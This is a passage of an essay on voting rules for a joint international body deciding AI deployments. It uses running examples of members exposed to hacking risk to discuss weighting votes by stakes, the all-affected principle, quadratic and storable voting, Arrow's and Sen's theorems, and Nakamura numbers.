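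A second argument is that those who pay should decide. This is reasonable when members can lose only money. If an Intelsat satellite failed, each member lost in proportion to its investment, so the voting weights roughly matched the stakes, as they should in Azrieli's model. The weights no longer match the stakes when a system can harm a member far beyond its investment.

Intelsat also relied on consent, rather than vote weights, to protect members from some financial risks. Under the special agreement printed with the UK Foreign Office text, no amendment could impose an extra financial obligation on a signatory without its consent, however small its share. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that no vote can impose an extra risk on a member without its consent, which is much stronger protection than the founders' clause.

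### A small contributor with a large exposure

Suppose A has 40% of the votes, B 30%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%, broadly in line with what each gains from deployment. Deployment passes by 95% to 5% in both the large-loss and small-loss cases. E could block it alone only if the threshold were above 95%, whereas with equal votes E could block it at any threshold above 80%.

The votes of E's allies also count for less. With equal votes, moderate concern for others was enough to bring C and D onto E's side and defeat deployment in the large-loss case. With weighted votes, C, D and E together hold only 30%. A and B still want to deploy, and their 70% meets even a two-thirds threshold. To block deployment, E must persuade A or B, who gain the most from it.

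If A were the exposed member, it could block deployment at the same threshold with its 40%. Weights based on investment protect an exposed member only if it is rich. But those who expect a profit have the most reason to invest, and E expects a loss. Weights based on capability have a similar bias, because a state with few advanced chips may also have older computer systems and fewer people to defend them. Under both measures, the members most at risk will often have the fewest votes.

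Under the Intelsat for AGI proposal, Australia would be among the better placed of the states exposed to the risk, because it is a founder. If it objected to the use of agents that might break into another Medicare portal, it could block deployment under the founders' clause with the support of three other founders. Without that clause, and if only the founders' equity counted, the United States could approve the deployment alone. A company in Hugging Face's position could invest in the project but would have no vote.

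Most of the exposed states would be outside the project. Forethought calls its choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything. That may well be right, and an excluded state could prefer nine governments to one, but it would still depend on those nine to object on its behalf.

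Such a state could try to buy votes. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that amount, buying all the equity for sale would cost the state $230 billion and give it 23% of the votes, too few to block a major decision without allies. The state would also have paid for almost a quarter of the system that threatens it.

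## Votes in proportion to what is at stake

If votes were weighted by stakes instead of money or capability, E would have 15 votes in the large-loss case and 6 in the small-loss case, while A, B, C and D would have 4, 3, 2 and 1. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, defend this as a general principle of democracy: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes."

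Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes as the difference a decision makes to people's interests, which include how well their lives go as well as how much money they have. Neither strong feelings about an issue nor expertise in it is enough to earn someone more votes. They object to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, arguing that expertise doesn't make people better at understanding the interests of others or more willing to advance them. An AI developer could therefore use its technical knowledge to persuade the other members, but not to claim extra votes.

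### Respect, autonomy and results

The usual argument for equal votes is that a group owes all its members equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal votes express equal respect only if everyone has about the same amount at stake, as citizens roughly do in a general election. Otherwise, people with a lot to lose have to submit to people who hardly care about the result.

They also argue from autonomy, people's control over their own lives. People should decide alone on matters that affect only them, such as what to believe. When decisions affect several people, everyone gains control over their own life if each person has more influence on the decisions that matter most to them and less on the rest. Equal votes on everything would also give people equal autonomy, but little of it, because the whole group would decide even the most personal matters. Letting towns settle local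 questions is a familiar way to apply the same idea.

Both arguments are less convincing when one side gains by putting the other at risk. A wants to earn money from a system that might break into E's computers, and E only wants to be left alone, yet the principle adds up both interests in the same units. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, which could give a company's lost revenue much less weight than a hospital's lost computers. The vote in the small-loss case might then go against deployment.

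Their remaining argument is that votes weighted by stakes produce the best results. It rests on a short theorem.

### Why the larger total wins

Let Iᵢ(x) stand for how well member i does if the group chooses option x. In a vote between x and y, member i's vote has weight |Iᵢ(x) − Iᵢ(y)|. If all members vote for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger total of Iᵢ across all members wins.

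To prove this, note that everyone who does better under x adds Iᵢ(x) − Iᵢ(y) to its votes, and everyone who does better under y adds Iᵢ(y) − Iᵢ(x) to the other side. Therefore

votes for x − votes for y = Σ Iᵢ(x) − Σ Iᵢ(y),

which is positive exactly when x has the larger total.

In the large-loss case, deployment fails by 15 votes to 10. In the small-loss case, it passes by 10 to 6, and E still loses 6. Either A or B could block it by siding with E, but neither has a reason to. The rule stops deployments that reduce the total, but it lets the others impose a loss on E whenever they gain more than E loses, without requiring them to compensate E.

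In the large-loss case, E has only 60% of the votes (15), but it holds all of the voting power because the other four can't outvote it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't insist that power match stakes exactly. The theorem is about weights, and in a small group it is often impossible to divide power in proportion to stakes. Two voters, for example, can either share power equally or leave one of them with all of it.

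The members would need new weights for every pair of options. E might have a stake of 14 in keeping a model from the general public but only 1 in keeping it from a few vetted companies. E's extra votes would also work against E if it underestimated its exposure and voted for deployment.

### Giving more weight to the worse off

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also state a more general form of the theorem, which applies a function f to each member's level of interests. Each member's weight becomes |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|, and the same proof shows that the option with the larger sum of f(Iᵢ) wins. If f is concave, so that its curve flattens as the level rises, a loss of a given size counts for more when it falls on someone who is already badly off.

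Suppose f is the square root and A, B, C and D each start at a level of 150. Their gains give them a combined weight of 0.41. If E also starts at 150 and is certain to lose 6, its weight is √150 − √144, or about 0.25, and deployment passes. If E starts at only 50, the same loss has a weight of √50 − √44, or about 0.44, and deployment fails.

The result can also change if E's expected loss of 6 is really a 4% chance of losing all of the 150 it starts with. If the members take the square root of each possible outcome and then average, E's weight is 0.04 × √150, or about 0.49, and deployment fails even though E started out as well off as the others. If they average first and then take the square root, E's weight is 0.25 again and deployment passes. The theorem doesn't involve probabilities, so the members would have to choose the order separately. They would also have to decide how sharply f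 should curve. As long as E's loss has a finite weight, enough small gains to other members can outweigh it.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that votes should be proportional to stakes, but they base the weights on autonomy alone and don't want groups to use them to pursue social justice. But they think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, so weighting by autonomy and weighting for social justice may often give similar results. They also believe that people's equal moral worth rules out sacrificing the vital interests of some for the benefit of others, except in extreme cases. This would protect E in the small-loss case if its loss affected a vital interest, but only as a limit on what a vote may decide, separate from the weights.

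### Who should vote at all

The proportionality principle gives some power to everyone with a stake in a decision and to no one else. It therefore implies the all-affected principle, under which people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. Under either principle, Services Australia and Hugging Face would have had a say in how OpenAI ran its agents, and a state outside a joint AI project but exposed to its risks would have a say in what the project deploys.

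Who is allowed to vote can change the result. Berndt Rasmussen describes a 2006 referendum in which about 53% of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a permanent congestion tax. Many people in the surrounding municipalities thought they should have a vote too, because they regularly drove into the city, and 14 municipalities held their own referendums. About 60% of those voters opposed the tax. Across the city and these municipalities combined, 52.5% of voters opposed it, although the municipalities that held a vote may have been those that most disliked the tax.

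The all-affected principle is hard to apply because whom a decision affects depends on its outcome. Suppose a joint project votes on whether to release a model that is good at hacking. If the project releases the model, a hospital outside it may suffer an attack. If it doesn't, the vote makes no difference to the hospital. Whether the hospital should have a vote would then depend on how the vote turned out.

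Giving a vote to everyone whom any possible decision might affect avoids this problem. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin defends the principle and accepts this broad reading, even though it appears to include everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of separating one group of voters from another.

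*The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes a narrower version that includes everyone who would feel the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. Applied to a joint AI project, this would exclude people whom the project could harm only through a far-fetched use of its powers. It would still include many outsiders, because if the project can license agents to use the live internet, an attack on an old server is a foreseeable consequence, and nearly every state has such servers.

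The main alternative, the all-subjected principle, gives votes to those who must obey the decision. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct the principle sympathetically but still find problems with its best version. It suits deployment decisions badly because it would give votes to the developers that must follow an AI body's rules but not to a hospital that only suffers the consequences.

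Weighting votes by stakes makes a huge electorate less of a problem, because people whom a deployment barely affects have almost no vote. But if there are enough of them, they can still change the result. If 100 million customers each gained 0.0000001 from deployment, they would add 10 votes in favour, and deployment would pass in the large-loss case by 20 to 15. In the small-loss case, adding ten outside hospitals that would each lose 1 makes deployment fail by 16 to 10. Both results are correct if the aim is to maximise total net gain, since the original figures left out people affected by the deployment. An exposed minority therefore can't assume that a wider electorate will vote its way.

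E would be much safer if only those whom a deployment would harm had a vote, because it would be the only voter in both cases and could block deployment every time. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* rejects the view that only harm gives people a claim to be included, and argues that who has a claim depends on the reasons behind the principle. If the reason is autonomy, benefits seem to count as well, because patients who need a medical AI system also have an interest in controlling what happens to them.

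Outside firms would probably need a government to vote for them, since no council could give a seat to every hospital. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept trustees for those who can't represent themselves, such as future generations, and would choose whoever is most likely to take correct account of their interests. They were writing about people, but the test is useful for firms too. A government that hopes to profit from its own AI industry may be a poor trustee for a small hospital.

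### How many votes a state should have

A state casts one vote on behalf of citizens who may disagree. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, derive the voting weights that maximise the total expected benefit to all citizens. A state's weight should equal the expected net benefit to its citizens of the outcome its representative votes for. If citizens have equally strong interests and a yes vote typically means that 62% are in favour and 38% against, the state's weight is 24% of its population.

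Suppose two states have 10 million people each. In the first, a deployment divides citizens 62% to 38%, so the state's weight is 2.4 million. In the second, 90% of people depend on the same vulnerable hospital software and would be better off without the deployment, while 10% would gain from it. The second state's weight is 8 million because its citizens are much more united.

Weights proportional to population can therefore be wrong. Barberà and Jackson give an example of three countries with one, one and three citizens. Each citizen is equally likely to support or oppose a change, independently of the others, and gains 1 if their preferred option wins and loses 1 if it doesn't. If votes are proportional to population, the largest country always decides, and the expected total gain across all citizens is 1.5. But that country's three citizens often disagree, so its majority outnumbers its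 minority by only 1.5 on average. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which let any two countries outvote the third and raise the expected total gain to 1.75.

The European Union faced this question when it set voting weights for the Council of Ministers. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large countries less weight than their share of the population, with a threshold of 73.9%. The Constitutional Convention of 2003 proposed weights proportional to population and a threshold of 65%. Barberà and Jackson show that either set of weights can be best, depending on how citizens' preferences are related within each country. If a large country contains many small groups that disagree independently, their differences mostly cancel out, and the country's weight should rise more slowly than its population.

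Their rule also allows a state's vote to have different weights for and against a change. Suppose a state's citizens would typically lose three times as much from deployment when the state votes no as they would gain when it votes yes. Each no vote should then count three times as much as a yes vote, so deployment needs more than three quarters of the votes. Weitzman's rule gives the same threshold when an excess is three times as bad as a shortfall.

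The result assumes that preferences in different states are independent, which is doubtful if hospitals everywhere run the same old software. Barberà and Jackson also acknowledge that maximising the total can treat citizens of different countries very unequally.

### Measuring stakes when the risk is in dispute

Someone has to set the weights before the vote, and members have a reason to exaggerate their stakes. If the weights came from the members' own reports, E could block deployment in the small-loss case by claiming it would lose 11. In the large-loss case, A could claim a gain of 10 instead of 4, and deployment would pass by 16 to 15.

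Independent assessors could do better, but they might still disagree by a factor of ten. If their estimates of E's chance of losing 150 range from 2% to 20%, E should have between 3 and 30 votes. Deployment passes easily if E has 3 votes, but E has complete control if it has 30, so a dispute about the evidence would become a dispute about voting rights.

The weights could instead depend on something assessors can count, such as how many hospitals in a state run software that no longer gets security updates. This number is harder to exaggerate than the probability of a catastrophe. But a state that gets extra votes for outdated software has less reason to replace it, and it would have to tell the other members where it is vulnerable. The count also misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

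Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group that knows its members' stakes may still need to vote rather than just add the stakes up, because it often knows roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. A water company, for example, would clearly have a large stake in the release of a model that finds software flaws, but it might support release so that it can use the model to repair its own systems, or oppose it for fear that attackers will use the model. This argument gives little reason to vote in the two running cases, because an assessor who estimates E's loss at 15 already knows how E will vote.

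*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) shows that weighted voting has some advantages even if nobody knows what members will want. A rule passes the paper's test if, whatever the pattern of preferences, at least one member gets its way more than half the time. If no member does, reversing every decision would serve every member at least as well. Only weighted majority rules without ties pass. A four-out-of-five threshold fails because, if every proposal has three supporters, in random combinations, the group rejects them all and each member gets its way only 40% of the time. But simple majority among five members passes, so the test doesn't show that E should have extra votes.

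Another approach is to give everyone the same total influence and let them choose where to use it. Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal of this kind by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who worry that votes in proportion to material interests would favour the rich. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a strong interest, and that a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site that a poor community depends on. They also object to the equal total, because they think people should have more say when more of their interests are at stake. Their objection is persuasive here, because a state with old computers might need to defend itself against every new model, while its neighbour has to worry about only one.

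Giving each member the same total influence across decisions has the advantage that assessors don't have to measure anyone's stake, because members who exaggerate how much one decision matters to them have less influence left for other decisions. Storable votes and quadratic voting both use this approach.

### Storable votes

*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) tested whether letting members save votes for the decisions they care most about helps a minority that always disagrees with the majority.

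The 167 participants were students at three American universities. In most sessions they voted in committees of five, in which three members always opposed the proposals and two always supported them. Each committee voted on two proposals. Everyone had to cast one vote on each and also had two bonus votes to use on either. For each proposal, the computer gave participants a random value between 1 and 100, which they earned if their side won. They learned the value of the second proposal only after voting on the first. The best simple strategy was to use both bonus votes on the first proposal if its value was above 50 and to save both if it was below.

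In some sessions, a proposal was worth different amounts to members of the same side. In others, it was worth the same amount to all of them, so they agreed on which votes mattered most. The table shows the results for committees of five.

| | Different values within a side | Same value within a side |
|---|---|---|
| Minority victories, predicted | 19% | 25% |
| Minority victories, observed | about 15% | 20–25% |
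| Minority member's earnings relative to a majority member's, predicted | 26% | 38.5% |
| Minority member's earnings relative to a majority member's, observed | 16–20% | 33–45% |

Under simple majority, the minority would have lost every decision and earned nothing. Many participants didn't follow the best strategy, but they fairly consistently cast more votes on decisions that were worth more to them, which was enough to bring the results close to the predictions.

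The minority's victories moderately reduced the total value in one setting and left it roughly unchanged in the other. Casella and colleagues measure total value on a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and always choosing the side with the larger total value scores 100. Compared with simple majority, storable votes scored almost 10 points lower on average when values differed among voters on the same side, and 2 points higher when they were the same. The theory had predicted a loss of 4 points and a gain of 7, respectively.

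The minority in the experiment was 40% of the committee, while E is 20%. With one vote per proposal and two bonus votes, E could cast at most three votes on a proposal, and the other four members would always cast at least four, so E could never win. Casella and colleagues prove that a minority of any size can sometimes win if there are more decisions than majority members and everyone has enough bonus votes. Since the majority has four members, E would need at least five decisions, so that the majority can't defend all of them when E saves its bonus votes for one.

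A later study, *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008), used survey responses instead of laboratory data to estimate what would happen if each voter had a bonus vote for one of several contests. When the minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest. If it did win, total welfare increased with a probability of 85–95%. With a bonus vote, E would still lose most of the time.

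### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, members spend credits to cast votes, and each additional vote on a decision takes more credits than the last. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, propose giving everyone a budget of these "voice credits" to spend over many decisions. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and v votes take v².

The square matters because it makes the number of votes that a member buys proportional to its stake. Let s be the member's stake, measured in credits, and p the probability that one additional vote changes the result. Buying v votes has an expected benefit of about psv and a cost of v². It is worth buying more as long as the benefit of another vote, ps, is greater than its cost, which is 2v for a small increase. The member therefore stops at

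v = ps / 2.

If everyone expects the same p, a member with twice the stake buys twice as many votes. The option with the larger total stake therefore wins, as it would if an assessor had measured everyone's stake correctly.

Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price always works. If v votes cost vᵃ credits, where a is greater than 1, a member buys votes in proportion to s^(1/(a − 1)). The table applies this formula to the two cases, omitting a common factor that doesn't affect who wins.

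| Price of v votes | Votes bought in proportion to | Large-loss case, for and against | Small-loss case, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | s² | 30 to 225, fails | 30 to 36, fails |
| v² | s | 10 to 15, fails | 10 to 6, passes |
| v³ | √s | 6.1 to 3.9, passes | 6.1 to 2.4, passes |

If the price of each additional vote rises too slowly, the member with the largest stake wins too often, and in the extreme case that member alone decides every outcome. If the price rises too quickly, everyone buys about the same number of votes, and the result is close to simple majority rule.

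The number of credits a member spends on votes is proportional to the square of its stake, so to protect itself in the large-loss case, E spends 7.5 times as many credits as the other four members combined. In the small-loss case, it spends 20% more than they do combined and still loses the vote.

The derivation also assumes that no member thinks its own purchase will noticeably change p. This is reasonable in a large population, and Lalley and Weyl report that under suitable conditions the welfare loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. They also cite calculations in which the losses are small in smaller populations, and laboratory experiments in which people bought votes roughly in proportion to their values. But members of a council of five would know one another's positions and could try to buy just enough votes to win.

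### Wealth, collusion and one-off decisions

If members paid for votes with real money, rich members would sacrifice less for each vote. Suppose each unit of money matters twice as much to E as to the others. E then buys half as many votes, and deployment passes in the large-loss case by 10 to 7.5. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that using money could be unjust, which is one reason to use credits distributed equally or otherwise fairly.

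Giving members equal credits causes a different problem for E, because their votes then reflect only how much each member cares about one decision relative to its other decisions. If E stands to lose 15 from every deployment, it has no reason to spend more credits on one than another, so it spreads them evenly. A does the same if it gains 4 from every deployment. E and A then have equal numbers of votes, although E has almost four times as much at stake. If B, C and D are in the same position as A, every deployment passes by four to one, as under simple majority.

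Storable votes have the same limitation. Casella and colleagues assume that minority and majority members care equally strongly on average, because otherwise they would need a basis for saying that one side's interests are greater. Both rules therefore help a member exposed to a few unusual deployments much more than one exposed to all of them. The body could give E a larger budget, but it would then have to measure E's exposure after all.

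Collusion can also overturn the result of quadratic voting. If A, B, C and D agree to act as one group in the large-loss case, each buys votes as if the group's entire gain of 10 were its own, and together they have 40 votes to E's 15. A member can also gain by spreading its credits among allies, because 100 credits buy 10 votes for a single member but 20 votes in total when split equally among four. Lalley and Weyl report that collusion rarely causes more than a small loss in welfare, and they consider quadratic voting much less fragile than earlier schemes that depended on precise payments. Those findings are reassuring for large electorates, but in the large-loss case four of the five members already share an interest in deployment.

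Quadratic voting also needs many decisions that each matter fairly little, so that unspent credits keep their value. Lalley and Weyl state this assumption and advise against high-stakes political uses without more small-scale experiments. If members expect to vote only once, saved credits are worthless, and everyone spends their whole budget whatever their stake. A and E would also have good reason to spend everything on a vote about a deployment that might ruin E and give A a lasting advantage. If B, C and D do the same and all five have equal budgets, E loses by four to one.

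## Choosing among more than two deployment plans

Members deciding on an AI system usually have more options than deploying it or leaving it unused. They could release it to everyone at once, release it in stages, exclude certain regions, or delay the release by six months. Majority rule gives a clear answer between two options unless the votes are tied, but it may not with three or more, even if every member has clear preferences.

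Suppose the five members are choosing among full release, staged release and no release of a new system. Their preferences differ from those in the large-loss and small-loss cases.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Full | Staged | None |
| C and D | Staged | None | Full |
| E | None | Full | Staged |

C and D want to try the system, but would rather have no release than a sudden full one. E wants no release. It likes the staged plan least because the first stage runs on E's systems, so E would find the faults for everyone else. Under a full release, the others would at least face the same faults at the same time and have a reason to fix them quickly.

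Full release beats staged release by three votes to two, with the support of A, B and E. Staged release beats no release by four to one. But full release loses to no release by three to two, because C, D and E prefer no release. Whichever plan the group selects, a majority prefers another one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. It can occur even when each member's own preferences are consistent.

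Of the 7,776 possible combinations of five rankings, 540 produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle would be about 7% if all combinations were equally likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more likely with more voters and more options, but even small systematic departures from random preferences can make them much rarer. Preferences about AI are not random, so the 7% is only a rough guide.

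The cycle here depends on whose systems the staged plan uses first. If they were volunteers' systems, E would probably prefer staged release to full release. Staged release would then beat full release by three to two and no release by four to one. Redesigning a plan can therefore do more good than changing the voting rule.

### Who sets the order of votes

With three plans, a group can always get a result by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the third. But when majority preferences form a cycle, the order of the votes determines which plan wins.

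| First vote | Plan that enters last | Result if members vote honestly | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full against staged | None | None | Staged |
| Staged against none | Full | Full | None |
| Full against none | Staged | Staged | Full |

If members vote honestly, the plan that enters last always wins. A would therefore hold the first vote between staged release and no release, and E would hold it between full and staged release. *Agenda control* is the power to determine the result by choosing the order of the votes. Levine and Plott demonstrated it in a Virginia Law Review article, which the blog post *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* recommends.

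Members who look ahead can defeat a simple manipulation. If E holds the vote between full and staged release first, A and B can see that full release would then lose to no release, their last choice. They therefore vote for staged release, which wins both votes. But each of the three plans still wins under one of the orders, so a chair who knows that the members look ahead can manipulate the result by choosing a different order.

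The group could fix the order of votes in its founding rules. Many legislatures vote on amendments first and put the surviving proposal against the status quo last. Here that order leads to no release if members vote honestly and to staged release if they look ahead. If a developer has already released the system to everyone, full release is the status quo and is voted on last, so honest voting would keep it in place. Drawing the order by lot would stop anyone from exploiting it, but the result would then depend on luck.

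### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could do better than majority voting. He considered rules that turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
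- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no member's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on each pair of options meets all of them except social ordering.

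Other rules avoid cycles but violate another condition. Under the Borda count, each member gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. In the example, staged release gets 11 points, full release 10 and no release 9. Suppose C and D now rank no release below full release. Full release rises to 12 points and wins, although no member has changed how it ranks full release against staged release. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

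It's debatable how much that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that surprisingly few people have tried to justify the independence condition. Gerry Mackie objects that the condition excludes information that is relevant in the ordinary sense. C and D originally preferred even no release to full release, which suggests they seriously objected to full release. A group could reasonably take that into account when comparing full release with staged release.

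Relaxing social ordering helps less. Arrow defended it partly because a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path it took, such as the order of votes. Charles Plott later showed that this doesn't require a full ranking, only that the group's strict preferences are consistent, even if its ties aren't. For example, the group could treat full release as tied with staged release, and staged release as tied with no release, yet still prefer full release to no release. But Allan Gibbard proved that if the other four conditions stay in place, every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, a set of members who can decide anything they all agree on and who each have a veto. Unanimity is one example, with all five members in the oligarchy, and a council of two states that must agree on everything is another.

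Arrow's theorem shows that every rule based on rankings alone will violate one of its conditions for some combination of preferences, but not how often this will happen or how much harm it will do. It doesn't apply to votes between two options, or to rules that also use information about how much members gain or lose. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that government by the will of the people is an illusion, as some political theorists, following William Riker, have concluded.

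Arrow's conditions also don't specifically protect an exposed minority. Weak Pareto requires a group to respect a preference that everyone shares, and non-dictatorship only prevents one member from always deciding the group's preference. A rule that ignored E completely could meet both conditions, as long as it didn't always follow the same other member.

### Voting strategically

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem in the 1970s about rules that select a winner instead of ranking all the options. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

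- Unrestricted domain: members may have any rankings.
- Resoluteness: the rule always selects exactly one option.
- Range: at least three options can win.
- Non-dictatorship: no member always gets the option it likes best among those that can win.
- Strategy-proofness: no member can ever get a result it prefers by reporting a false ranking.

Suppose each member in the example names one plan, the plan with the most votes wins, and ties go to the more cautious plan. If everyone names their first choice, full release and staged release get two votes each, and the plan not to release gets one, from E. The tie goes to staged release, E's last choice. E does better by naming full release, which then wins with three votes. Someone who read only the voting record would conclude that E, the most exposed member, wanted the system released to everyone.

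Some strategic voting is unobjectionable. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees call a strategic vote sincere when the voter supports a compromise it prefers to the likely winner, as some supporters of Ralph Nader did by voting for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election. E's vote is sincere in this sense, but the other members can no longer use it as evidence of which plans are dangerous.

The theorem doesn't show that members will often vote strategically. To do so, they need to know how the others will vote, and under some rules calculating which false ranking would help is extremely hard. But neither obstacle is likely to stop a council of five that has negotiated for months, because the members know one another's positions and three plans allow only six strict rankings. Letting members give points or grades instead of rankings doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard proved that under any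 non-dictatorial procedure with at least three possible outcomes and no element of chance, a member's best vote sometimes depends on how the others vote.

Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof, so one solution is to offer members only two plans. But then whoever chooses the two plans has a lot of power. In the example, C and D could get their first choice by putting only staged release and no release to a vote.

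### Higher thresholds and vetoes

A higher threshold can prevent cycles. In the example, the cycle arises because A, B and E prefer full to staged release, A, B, C and D prefer staged release to none, and C, D and E prefer no release to full release. No member belongs to all three coalitions. A member that did would prefer full to staged, staged to none and none to full, so its own preferences would form a cycle. A cycle among members with consistent preferences is therefore possible only if the winning coalitions that support its steps have no member in common.

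The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura turned this observation into an exact test in 1979. The Nakamura number of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. His theorem, as stated in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), is that there is always an option that no winning coalition wants to replace if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number.

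| Votes needed | Nakamura number | Cycles are impossible with |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 3 | Up to two options |
| Four of five | 5 | Up to four options |
| All five, or any winning coalition that must include E | Infinite | Any finite number of options |

When four of five votes are enough, each winning coalition leaves out at most one member. It takes five such coalitions, each leaving out a different member, for no member to belong to all of them. A veto holder belongs to every winning coalition, so any set of winning coalitions has at least that member in common.

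Requiring four votes out of five would prevent cycles among full release, staged release, regional exclusion and no release. But if the members add a six-month delay as a fifth plan, a cycle becomes possible again. This would take an unusual combination of preferences, in which the members all rank the plans in the same circular order but each starts with a different plan.

Avoiding cycles this way often leaves a group unable to choose. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) examines which properties a rule must give up to have a large Nakamura number. Without a veto holder, a rule can have a number above three only if the members can split into two sides with neither side able to win. If a change requires four votes in the example, the only change that can pass is from no release to staged release. If the system has not been released, the group moves to staged release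 and stays there. If a developer has already released it to everyone, the group is stuck with full release because neither alternative has the four votes needed to replace it.

Giving E a veto prevents a cycle but effectively lets E decide the outcome. Suppose any change needs three votes, including E's, and a staged release is under way. A, B and E vote to replace it with a full release. C, D and E then vote to replace the full release with no release, and E blocks any further change. The group ends up with no release, although four of its five members preferred a staged release to none.

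The guarantee against cycles holds only if E must agree to every change, including restrictions. If E has a veto only over wider deployment, the others can outvote it on restrictions, so E no longer belongs to every winning coalition and cycles can return.

### When each state decides for its own territory

Regional exclusion lets each state decide what runs on its own territory, so a state can keep out a system it doesn't want. But even this modest right can conflict with what all the states want, as Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. Sen's original example was about which of two people, if either, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same conflict can occur between a state that develops an AI system and its neighbour when there is only enough hardware to run the system in one place.

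| Preference | Developer state | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| First | System runs in the neighbour's territory | System runs nowhere |
| Second | System runs in the developer state | System runs in the neighbour's territory |
| Third | System runs nowhere | System runs in the developer state |

The developer state wants the system to run but would prefer any accident to happen abroad. Its neighbour doesn't want the system at all. If the system has to run somewhere, the neighbour would rather host it, because an accident across the border would harm the neighbour anyway, and hosting the system would let its own inspectors switch it off.

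Suppose each state has the final say over its own territory. The developer state prefers running the system at home to not running it at all. The neighbour prefers that the system run nowhere rather than host it. But both states prefer running it in the neighbour's territory to running it in the developer state. The group ranking therefore has a cycle: the developer state ranks above nowhere, nowhere ranks above the neighbour, and the neighbour ranks above the developer state. If both states use their rights, the system runs in the developer state, although both would prefer the neighbour to host it.

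Sen's theorem states that if members may have any preferences, no rule can simultaneously avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences and give each of at least two members the final say over at least one pair of options. The proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, so switching to a rule that violates it, such as the Borda count, doesn't avoid the problem.

One response is to ignore "meddlesome" preferences about other people's private affairs. This works well for reading habits but badly here, because the neighbour has good reason to care about a system across the border that could harm its hospitals. Other critics, including Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, argue that Sen's condition misrepresents what a right is. A state's right to control its territory is arguably a freedom to act there, and doesn't require the group to rank the outcomes in any particular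 way. Treating the right this way removes the logical contradiction but still leaves both states with a result they like less than an available alternative.

The two states could instead agree that the neighbour will host the system. But once the hardware has moved, the neighbour would prefer to switch it off, and its right over its own territory allows it to. The developer state will therefore agree only if the neighbour gives up part of that right while the agreement lasts.

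A right over territory also gives no control over a system that runs elsewhere. A ban on running OpenAI's agent in Australia, for example, wouldn't have kept it out of the Medicare portal.

### A single scale of access

Cycles can't occur if members disagree only about how far to go along a single scale. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied *single-peaked* preferences, where each member has a favourite point on a common scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. He proved that with such preferences and an odd number of members, the median member's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

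No ordering of the three plans makes the preferences in the example single-peaked. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last, but here each plan is somebody's last choice.

On the earlier scale of access from 0 (no use) to 4 (free public access), A and B preferred level 4, C 3, D 2 and E 0, so the median is 3. Hervé Moulin showed that choosing the median is also strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. D wants a level below 3, but reporting 0 instead of 2 wouldn't help, because the median would still be 3. D could change the result only by reporting a level above 3, which would move the median further from the 2 it prefers.

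The drawback is that E influences the result only as one of the members below the median. If E had preferred level 2 and then learned of a weakness that would let the system destroy E's power grid, lowering its vote to 0 would still leave the result at 3. The average, 2.6, would give E more influence, but it would also reward exaggeration. D could falsely report 0 and bring the average down to 2.2, close to its preferred level.

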